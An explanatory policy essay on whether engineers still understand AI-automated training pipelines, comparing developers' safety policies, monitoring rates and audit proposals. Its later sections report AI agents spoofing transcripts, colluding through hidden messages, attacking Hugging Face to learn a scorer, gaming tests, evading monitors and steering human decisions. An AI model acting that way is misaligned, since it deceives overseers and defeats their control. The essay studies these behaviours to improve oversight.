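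Oertel and colleagues tested how well 35 students, academics and professional developers could find planted faults in code they had written themselves, code they had produced with an AI chat, and code they had never seen. Participants found 88.5% of the faults in their own code, 80% in the AI-assisted code and 66.9% in the unseen code, so prompting an AI and fitting its answers together evidently teaches people something about the code. Using the AI also saved them about ten minutes of programming per task, while the later search for faults took only 30 seconds longer. Each task involved writing a single function. For tasks this small, using the AI looks worthwhile unless one of the missed faults is serious, but three participants who saw little or no difference in their understanding expected one to appear on larger tasks.

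Qiao and colleagues had fifteen graduate students add features to a larger program of about 3,800 lines, first without the AI assistant GitHub Copilot and then with it. The students completed more of the work with Copilot but understood the program no better, even though they had already spent half an hour working on it. Finished work that passes its tests is therefore weak evidence that anyone understands it.

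Other trials suggest that AI can help people learn. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations on a later supervised test taken without AI. The gains were largest among people who asked for explanations. Trials with a total of 1,222 participants found the opposite effect, mainly among people who asked for solutions.

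None of these experiments followed a professional team that had worked with an AI-written system for months. They also mostly used models that are now old or small. Newer agents need less help from engineers, so the engineers have fewer chances to learn how the code works. The results justify testing a firm's engineers, but a regulator can't use them to predict how a particular team would score.

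### Reactor operators and airport screeners

Some industries already test people instead of taking their employers' word that they are competent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses everyone who operates the controls of a commercial reactor. Candidates must score at least 80% on a written exam and pass an operating test. Part of the operating test takes place in a simulator, where examiners introduce equipment failures and watch how the crew responds. Once licensed, operators take an operating test every year and a written exam every two years. Anyone who fails must retrain and pass a retest before returning to the controls.

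A nuclear plant's staff usually write the operator licensing exam, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews and approves it. An AI developer and its regulator could divide the work the same way, since few outsiders know a training pipeline well enough to write good questions. But a reactor's design changes slowly, while an agent can rewrite a pipeline stage overnight, so a two-year-old test result would be almost useless for that stage.

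Airport security tests screeners with planted faults during ordinary work. Software adds a fictional image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was a test. Agencies rarely publish the detection rates, but checkpoints have sometimes done very poorly in covert tests with physical objects. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons and explosives past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Investigators hid some items on their bodies, so the result doesn't measure how well screeners read X-rays, but it does show that a checkpoint can fail badly even when its staff take frequent tests.

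People also search better when they expect to find something. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. An engineer who knows that an examiner has planted faults will therefore probably find more than she would in an ordinary review. To measure how well engineers catch faults in ordinary reviews, a company could plant faults in changes awaiting review, as long as its software reliably removed them before the changes went live.

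Strict tests can encourage cheating too. In 2014, the US Air Force discovered that dozens of nuclear missile officers at a base in Montana had cheated on a monthly proficiency test by sharing answers, or had known about the cheating. The pass mark was 90%, but officers felt they needed 100% to be promoted.

### An audit for one team

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 articles and posts, mostly by software practitioners, about the loss of understanding. One of these proposes a quarterly check in which a team picks files that change often, identifies those that AI wrote, and finds out whether two engineers can explain each one. Nobody has shown that this works, but it is a sensible starting point for a team of, say, 12 engineers whose agents have written a training pipeline with 50 stages.

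In this audit, the examiner tests ten stages. Four are the ones that could do the most damage to every model, and the examiner draws the other six at random from the remaining 46. The team keeps a list of two engineers who can repair each stage, and it learns which stages are in the sample on the morning of the test. The two engineers for a stage work separately, for four hours each:

| Test | Task | Time | Pass mark |
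|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Ten new cases, evenly split between two outcomes | 30 minutes | 8 correct |
| Questioning | Three design choices | 45 minutes | 2 points out of 3 on each |
| Change without AI | One alteration on a supervised computer | 75 minutes | Passes tests the engineer hasn't seen |
| Planted faults | Three faults in a copy of the stage | 90 minutes | The team finds 27 of 30 |

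Someone guessing would get at least eight predictions right about 5% of the time. A stage passes if one of its two engineers passes the first three tests. For the four critical stages, both engineers must pass, so that the company doesn't depend on one person. In questioning, an engineer can earn full points for answering "We know of no other reason" if the records support that answer and she can say what the choice does. An engineer who reports more than two false faults in a stage gets no credit for the real faults she finds there.

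The team finds a fault if either engineer does. If each engineer misses 20% of the faults, as in the experiment with AI-assisted code, and their misses are independent, the team misses only 4%. It then has a 97% chance of finding at least 27 of the 30 faults. If both engineers always miss the same faults, that chance falls to 12%, because the second engineer adds nothing. A team whose engineers each miss half the faults, again independently, passes about 4% of the time. The pass mark of 27 therefore separates good teams from bad ones fairly well, but a score of 27 rules out only miss rates above about 24%.

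The 20 sittings take 80 hours of engineers' time and 80 hours of examiners' time. If preparing the material takes 12 hours per stage and marking everything takes 20 hours, the total is 300 hours, or about 1.5% of the hours that 12 people work in a year. The preparation time is a guess, and AI could reduce it. Balepur and colleagues used a model to tailor questions to each student's program and found few errors when they checked.

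Failing the test must have consequences for the company. If a stage fails, agents can't change it until an engineer passes a new version of the test. If nobody passes within two weeks, the company goes back to the last version of the stage that someone could explain. The company can't start training a new model while a critical stage is failing. If three stages fail, or the team finds fewer than 27 faults, the examiner tests another ten stages at the company's expense. Engineers should face no penalty for a low score, because a penalty would give them the same reason to cheat that the missile officers had.

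Suppose nobody understands five of the 46 less critical stages. One audit has a 52% chance of including at least one of those five, and two audits a year have a 77% chance. That 77% is above the 67% needed for deterrence in the earlier example, provided the tests then expose the problem and a regulator can fine the company for it.

### When nobody understands the whole system

Neither human legibility nor this audit requires any one person to understand a whole system. A developer could rightly object to such a requirement, since no one person understands all of any large system, AI-written or not. Tavantzis and colleagues likewise treat a gap in one engineer's knowledge as a problem only when no colleague can fill it.

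But testing stages one at a time could miss faults that arise only when stages interact. Suppose the duplicates stage removes 38% of Welsh pages, and a later stage drops any language with too few pages left. Welsh could disappear from the training data even if each engineer could explain her own stage perfectly. Reactor examiners deal with this by testing operators as a crew. The pipeline audit could likewise end with a joint exercise in which four engineers trace such a fault. A half-day exercise would add 16 hours of engineers' time, plus preparation.

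### Understanding that comes from an AI

An engineer may also know only what an AI told her about the code, but this doesn't necessarily make her understanding worse. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes an experiment in which programmers answered 90% of comprehension questions correctly when a tool attached short AI explanations to newly generated code, compared with 65% when they used an ordinary chatbot. Few engineers could study 50 stages without such help, and banning it would make the legibility tax much higher.

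The explanation could be wrong in a way the engineer can't detect. One practitioner quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues warns that an AI may "invent a confident-sounding reason, which is worse than admitting it doesn't know". If the same model wrote the stage, explained it to her and drafted the exam, all three could contain the same mistake, and she would get full marks for repeating it. Using a different company's model to draft the exam would help, but models trained on similar data may share some errors.

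The examiner should therefore compare her answers with what the stage does when it runs, not with another explanation. Even then, a false reason can predict the same result as the true one. "It separates copies from templates" and "it scored best on the benchmark" both fit a threshold of 0.83. To tell them apart, the examiner needs a case where they predict different thresholds, such as a new benchmark with more Welsh in it. If the agent is rerun on that benchmark and picks 0.91, the explanation about templates was probably wrong.

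## What frontier developers have promised about automated AI research

No law yet requires frontier developers to test their engineers in this way. For automated AI research, the public mostly has to rely on the developers' promises, which cover a good deal about risk but very little about understanding.

### The demand for understanding

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, April 2025) is the clearest statement of what a developer would have to promise. It makes four recommendations, which followed a two-day workshop of 20 people from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking. The first is that frontier developers should "thoroughly understand the safety-critical details" of how they train their systems, test them and establish that they are safe, even when AI agents do most of that work. The other three concern agents that misuse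 the company's computers, disclosure of dangers to the developer's home government, and protection against theft.

In 2024 an international group of scientists called for a red line against AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. But nobody had worked out what would make that approval meaningful. For example, a manager who clicks "approve" on 200 changes a day has technically approved them all. The workshop tried to fill this gap.

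Safety-critical details include the training process, the design of safeguards and the experiments that evaluate risk. Whether the stage that removes duplicates is safety-critical would depend on what it removes. If it only makes the model's Welsh worse, the problem is commercial. But the training data might also contain 5,000 nearly identical conversations in which a model refuses to help build a weapon. Because the stage could delete most of them as duplicates, somebody at the company would need to know how it works.

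Clymer and colleagues are mainly worried about sabotage. An agent with its own goals might plant harmful training data, fake the result of a safety experiment, or keep quiet about another model's bad behavior. They therefore want developers to inspect training data and check experimental code. They also say developers shouldn't let AI systems assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems, and should both know and "fully understand" the facts of how they build their models. A complete log would let developers know those facts, but it wouldn't meet the other recommendations.

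The recommendation should be in place by the time AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define that point as when losing the agents would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. Anthropic, where Claude writes more than 90% of merged code, may well have passed that point, although no company seems to have published the comparison. Clymer and colleagues also estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a developer that started the day the paper came out might still not be ready.

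The paper isn't binding, and it doesn't explain how to check that a developer understands its own training process. An audit like the one in the previous section would be one way to check.

### What the policies contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, identifies nine elements that many of the policies share, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and conditions for halting development. None of the nine elements addresses whether staff understand what they have built.

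The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the same gap, because a developer could raise its grade without making its research any easier for people to follow. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The indicators include whistleblowing, watermarks and outside testing. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

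The table lists what six companies have promised. Anthropic's row follows the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026. The other rows describe the institute's findings and the documents in METR's comparison, which the companies may have revised since.

| Developer | Promise | Trigger | Who decides | Must people understand the research? | Can the firm change it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
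| **Anthropic** | Log critical development work, have AI analyze the logs, publish risk reports; delay only in certain competitive situations | AI could replace all its researchers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No | Yes, with its board's approval |
| **OpenAI** | Safeguards before release at the High level, and during development at the Critical level | High: AI helps each researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would. Critical: fully automated AI research | Company leadership, which can override its safety advisers | No | Yes |
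| **Google DeepMind** | Mitigations once a model reaches a set capability level | AI greatly speeds up AI progress or could automate a research team's work | Unclear who could halt deployment without the executives | No | Yes |
| **Meta** | Stop development if it can't reduce a critical risk | Cyber, chemical and biological threats; none for automated research | A leadership team | No | Yes |
| **Microsoft** | Assess the model and apply mitigations suited to its risk level | A high or critical rating for autonomy, which includes AI research | Executives or their delegates | No | Yes |
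| **xAI** | Thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" | Malicious use and loss of control; none for automated research | No procedure links a crossed threshold to a release decision | No | Yes |

The triggers measure what a model can do or how fast the field is moving. A company could lose the ability to explain its training pipeline long before any trigger applied, because an agent that can't replace a research team can still leave a threshold in the pipeline that no one understands.

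Several promises also don't require safeguards until a model is about to be released, which may be too late for automated research. This research happens in internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, so the model could spend months rewriting the pipeline before the safeguards are in place. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. It credits Google DeepMind with adding internal deployment to its framework and mentions Meta's newer provisions on loss of control. It found no test results on AI research from xAI.

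A developer's own safety policy can become partly enforceable by law. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state can fine those that don't. But each company writes its own framework and can amend it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification. Anthropic handles the law's requirements in separate compliance documents, so breaking its better-known policy would not necessarily break the law. The company could also keep its stronger promises voluntary and make only weaker ones enforceable, though having separate documents doesn't show that it has done so.

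### Anthropic's plan to watch everything

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the most detailed promise about automated research. The company plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to analyze them, a state it calls "eyes on everything." The analysis is meant to find security threats, suspicious behavior by people or AI systems, and training that conflicts with the public document describing how Claude should behave.

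The change to the duplicates stage would probably pass all three checks. The logs would contain the agent's forty trials, so an investigator could reconstruct what it had done. But the agent broke no rule and leaked nothing, and a similarity threshold doesn't conflict with any principle about how a model should behave. So nothing would prompt the system to flag the change.

This plan comes from the policy's row on AI that can automate research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if capability normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

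The July revision made the second test harder to meet. The test isn't met if AI's contribution rises but progress from other sources slows enough to keep the overall pace flat. That is reasonable if the danger is runaway acceleration, but it makes the test a poor way to detect lost understanding, because a company could hand over most of its research to agents and keep improving at last year's rate without meeting the test.

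Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic said in a November filing with the US securities regulator that it may soon meet its definition of dramatic acceleration. They also cite a METR assessment that AI is probably helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is good enough for the company to go ahead. If their case rests heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve. Staff can report breaches anonymously. About once a year an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but that review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive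 outcomes". The firm could confirm that the two officials signed a report without checking whether anyone understood the training process it described.

Anthropic has reported small breaches of its own policy. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, the company said that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. That decision may well have been right, but it also shows how a company that writes its own rule can respond to a breach by relaxing the rule.

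Anthropic's risk reports, which assess the dangers from its models, are fairly candid about the quality of its own work. Its policy calls for a new report every three to six months. According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the August 2026 report ran to 186 pages, and its part on automated research was less formal than its part on misaligned AI. In an April assessment of its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think they posed significant safety risks at that model's level, but said they reflected a standard of rigor that "would be insufficient for more capable future models". In a February document, Anthropic had predicted that models as capable as its own research scientists would routinely carry out major technical work "with very little human oversight". It describes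 this as a danger to prepare for, but doesn't promise to prevent it by keeping people involved.

### How the pause pledge became conditional

The earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated Anthropic's simpler commitment from 2023 not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had safeguards that would keep the risk acceptably low. Anthropic would have to wait until those safeguards were ready, whatever its rivals did.

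Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced that promise on February 24, 2026. The policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and what the whole industry should do in separate columns, and the company says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally." It cites a collective action problem: if one developer pauses development to build safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier.

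An appendix describes what remains of the pledge:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their standard and delay as long as that takes.
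- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

The first two commitments cover a comfortable lead and a race among careful companies. Neither covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest. In that case, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing". This corresponds to the case in the earlier payoff table where B has already cut legibility, and A earns 7 by keeping its systems legible or 9 by cutting legibility too.

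Anthropic also concedes in the appendix that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. A conditional promise therefore depends on someone finding out what rivals are doing. If an embedded evaluator could show each developer that the others had strong safeguards, the second commitment would start to apply as written.

The company's argument has some merit. If only one company pauses, the total risk may not fall, for the same reason that a firm loses money if it alone keeps its systems understandable. But Anthropic also says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the unconditional pledge in anticipation of that situation. Two weeks before the change, it had written that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the old policy's threshold for automated AI research. Crossing it would have required a written case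 about the risks of misaligned models, not an automatic pause, so the timing doesn't show that the company was escaping a pause. It does mean that Anthropic dropped the pledge before it had to give up very much to keep it.

The compliance condition helps explain why such a pledge is fragile. Suppose a six-month pause would cost a developer 10% of a year's revenue, while breaking its promise would cost it 1% in lost customers and staff. The promise won't hold even if everyone is certain to notice the breach. The developer can also avoid a breach altogether by publishing a new version of the pledge first.

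Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it acknowledges the change publicly and stays more protective than that developer. The Future of Life Institute concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and it asks Anthropic to reverse its change. Its reviewers' complaints include a "moving goalpost".

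Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed having the option of a joint pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive says he would support one. According to the institute, all three would require several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on the same verifiable terms. None offers to stop first, and the proposals don't define what would start or end the pause.

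### How much of the work people read

A promise about oversight is easier to judge next to what a company does now. Pistillo and colleagues, whose report calls the gradual transfer of research to AI agents "handoff", put together Anthropic's published figures on how people check its internal agents. The figures cover one week on the company's most-used internal platform:

| Stage | Transcripts a week | Share of all transcripts |
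|---|---|---|
| Agents produce | 50 to 100 million | 100% |
| AI monitors flag | About 100,000 | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| People read | About 50 | 0.00005% to 0.0001% |

The arithmetic is correct. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but it says its monitors flag one or two in every thousand, so 100,000 flags imply 50 to 100 million transcripts. People read one flag in 2,000, which is between one transcript in a million and one in two million. The report's headline figure of "less than 0.01%" is at least a hundred times higher than its own estimate for Anthropic. It seems to be a loose upper limit that also covers OpenAI, whose disclosures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding transcripts go to a person.

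The table combines the number and rate of flags from a post by Anthropic's research institute with the 50 transcript readings from the August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's post about that report, describes the same step, in which a second system filters out false alarms and researchers who specialize in controlling AI read the roughly 50 transcripts that remain. If the number of transcripts grew between the institute's post and the risk report, the true share would shift a little but still be tiny.

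But the executive summary overstates the point by presenting its figure as the total that people review. The body of the report refers more precisely to "dedicated human safety review". Engineers also see their agents' work when they use it, correct it or approve it for merging, and the contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists informal monitoring during ordinary use as a safeguard. Nobody has published how much people read this way, so the share of agents' work that people see is unknown, though it is surely larger than one in a million.

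People who review transcripts for safety are also looking for misconduct. If they read all 100,000 flagged transcripts, they would catch more misbehaving agents, but they might never open the transcript in which an honest agent picked 0.83. A developer could therefore improve this figure a thousandfold without understanding its pipeline any better.

Anthropic warned in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Pistillo and colleagues attribute this statement to frontier companies, but the quotation comes only from Anthropic's document. It describes a possibility and doesn't indicate how often this happens. The same sentence also mentions relying on the model for tasks that affect the integrity of evaluations, so Anthropic was publicly warning that its teams might not fully understand some of the details that Clymer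 and colleagues said a developer must thoroughly understand.

People can also be too slow. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person started reading three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a serious incident might produce 5,000 flags at once. At 50 a week, reading them would take almost two years. A company would assign more people in an emergency, but those people would need to know the system well enough to judge what they were reading.

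### The case for AI reviewers

The best argument for letting AI do most of the reviewing is the number of transcripts. If a person needed ten minutes for each one, reading 50 million a week would take more than 200,000 people working full time. No developer employs close to that many, so without AI review, developers would realistically have to leave nearly all of the work unread or run far fewer agents.

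AI reviewers are also fast, and they don't get bored. After problems with its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that watches for models trying to break out of a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A person reading the transcript a few days later would be too late to prevent an escape.

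Suppose 1,000 of 50 million transcripts contain sabotage. People who read 50 at random have about a 0.1% chance of seeing any of the 1,000. An AI monitor that reads every transcript and recognizes 60% of the sabotage would flag 600. On these numbers, the monitor would find far more sabotage than the people would, even if they recognized every case they read.

But the 600 would be mixed in with more than 99,000 false alarms. If people read 50 flags at random, they would have only a 26% chance of finding any sabotage. To do better, they need the second system to discard the false alarms and keep the real ones. Anthropic said that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the steps in which AI summarizes flagged transcripts and people review them, according to Pistillo and colleagues. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. So the companies have tested their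 monitors more thoroughly than the steps that determine what people see.

The monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, and they can't flag activity they aren't given. Anthropic has acknowledged that its monitoring can be disabled in simple ways, and OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring switched off. If an agent rewrites the program that collects transcripts for the monitor, the company needs an engineer who understands that program to notice that something is missing.

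AI can also steer the people who are supposed to make the final decision. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial on experts' research decisions, in which each expert worked with an AI agent that had secret instructions to favor one option. The experts chose that option 86% of the time. An executive who relies on an AI's summary to decide whether to start training could be steered in a similar way, and their approval would then reflect the AI's preference.

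AI review could still be useful. A developer could use it to find the 50 changes a month that most affect its next model, then have engineers study those changes until they can explain them. That would be a better use of the engineers' time than reading transcripts at random. It would also be consistent with the demand from Clymer and colleagues, who object to relying on AI's judgment of safety evidence without good reason to trust it, but not to using AI as a tool. But the developer would have to promise that engineers will study the changes until they can explain them, and no company in the table has. Anthropic comes closest. Its November filing says it is considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as AI takes on more of its research, but it hasn't said which decisions, or what the person approving them would have to know.

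## How outsiders check a developer's claims

Most of what the public knows about how developers oversee automated research comes from the developers. Outsiders can check this information by reading documents and logs, interviewing employees, testing the models or hearing from whistleblowers. Any of these methods can mislead, often because the developer controls what outsiders see.

### What an outsider can look at

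Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows the limits of checking a developer's claims from published documents. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, which METR thought revealed little about overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report rested substantially on evidence Anthropic hadn't published, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of that evidence through other projects, but ordinary readers couldn't check it.

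Interviews can reveal what documents leave out if employees feel free to talk. If they don't, an assessor can't conclude from their silence that they have no complaints. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had led the 2025 paper on monitorability. They believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also said that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

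Direct tests depend less on anyone's honesty, but models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Testing a finished model also wouldn't show why the duplicates threshold is 0.83.

A whistleblower can raise a problem that no inspector thought to ask about, though she may know only her own part of the system. California's Senate Bill 53 limits its special protections to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who runs the duplicates stage probably wouldn't qualify, and a report that nobody at the company can explain that stage may not describe a danger serious enough for the law to cover.

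### What a tamper-evident log proves

Someone might also change the logs before an inspector arrives. A hash chain makes such changes visible. Software gives each entry a short fingerprint, calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint.

In a toy version for the agent's trials of the duplicates threshold, the software starts with a fingerprint of 10. For each trial, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the threshold without its decimal point, and keeps the last two digits as the new fingerprint.

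| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Tried 0.75 | 10 × 7 + 75 = 145 | 45 |
| Tried 0.90 | 45 × 7 + 90 = 405 | 05 |
| Adopted 0.83 | 5 × 7 + 83 = 118 | 18 |

The company sends the last fingerprint, 18, to a regulator that evening. If someone later changes 0.90 to 0.80, the second fingerprint becomes 95 and the last becomes 48, which no longer matches the regulator's copy. The regulator can therefore detect the change without storing any of the record itself.

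With a two-digit fingerprint, a forger could easily alter another entry to get back to 18. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same fingerprint. Without the regulator's copy, the company could change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint undetected.

This proves only that the record hasn't changed since the regulator received the fingerprint. The entries may have been false or incomplete from the start. The chain also doesn't show that anyone read the entries or understood why the agent preferred 0.83.

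A hash chain can expose later edits to a log, but it preserves entries that were false when they were written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some of this spoofing, all of it small in scale. METR didn't see agents successfully edit a log afterward.

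### An investigation that needed AI to read the record

METR was investigating an attack that took place in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation, on a test of hacking skills. Some found that they could leave messages for each other in the internal system they used to install software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

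Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they had already found a way to work out the answers without solving them. But they believed a scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they didn't rely on this method. That belief, which METR thinks was wrong, led them to research ways of falsifying the transcripts. A company that tells its agents an inspector will read their logs may likewise give some of them a reason to fake the logs.

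Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long. If all three had read for eight hours a day, they would have had less than seven minutes for each transcript. So they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages.

The AI agents METR used as analysts were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The main analyst was GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. About 5% of the attacking agents were copies of the same model. METR saw no specific case of the analysts lying but couldn't rule it out. It also said that without them, a similar investigation would have been impossible in the time available.

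Outside assessors can therefore end up in the same position as the developer, approving an AI's account of what other AIs did. Checking a random sample of the AI's factual claims against the transcript would help. If an assessor checks 59 claims and finds no mistakes, probably fewer than 5% of all the claims are wrong. Using another developer's model as the analyst would also help, but neither method would catch an important event that the AI had left out.

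OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation. The investigation covered events only through July 13, although agents later compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR didn't examine how OpenAI ran its internal investigation or what OpenAI planned to fix. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed METR to quote only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, whereas METR's private report had used more than a hundred. METR said these redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise.

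The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took a week or more after the trouble began to work out that the hackers were its own models. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. No outside check would have helped in the first days, because OpenAI didn't know there was anything to investigate. A duty to report incidents covers only those a company has noticed, and a company will notice fewer of them if it doesn't understand its systems as well.

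### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make that difference explicit.

| Level | What the auditor works from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | The best access assessors get today, with heavy reliance on what the company provides; mostly covers particular systems | Recommended baseline for frontier AI |
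| **AAL-2** | More non-public information and less reliance on company statements; covers risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| **AAL-3** | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across all the relevant systems and internal processes | Not yet feasible |
| **AAL-4** | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors should get more access at higher levels. This can include a model's internal workings, the training process, records of how the company allocates computing power and makes decisions, and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a company might show some material only on its premises, to a few auditors under a strict nondisclosure agreement. METR's investigation was probably closer to AAL-1 than AAL-2. METR had over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but its investigation covered one incident and relied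 on OpenAI's word for some of the facts.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal deployment as well as products. The risks they list for auditors to examine are misuse, unintended behavior, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. They don't list human legibility, but an auditor with access to the training process and the engineers could use the kind of team audit described earlier to test whether staff understand the pipeline, and would need little further access to do so.

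They also say that an audit's findings should lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. For example, a finding that two engineers can explain the duplicates stage would expire as soon as an agent rewrote that stage, even if the certificate was valid for a year.

### What state laws require

California's SB 53 requires a developer's published safety framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use of its models. The developer must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks. Developers do these assessments themselves, and the law doesn't require an independent audit, only a description of how they use outside assessors. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

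A developer with $20 billion in revenue and a legibility tax of 2% could save $400 million a year by cutting legibility, which is 400 times the maximum fine for one violation. Doing so might not break the law unless the developer's own framework promised that people would understand its research.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar model. Developers must publish a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act doesn't require an independent audit either.

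In September 2026, California approved a second law, Senate Bill 813, which aims to establish independent verification organizations to check developers. This could increase the supply of qualified auditors, but that wouldn't by itself make developers hire them. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor who only compared a company's conduct with the company's own framework could still miss a loss of human understanding of its AI systems, which those frameworks don't cover. Congress could also override these state laws in whole or in part.

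Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that current reporting rules, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, either cover internal AI research inadequately or don't specify which indicators a company must report. A developer can therefore comply by describing its research only in general terms.

### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised the same at OpenAI. At the end of the month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it.

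The parties then had to negotiate what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an Indian Express article carrying Reuters reporting, said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking, on October 5, strict control over publication. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

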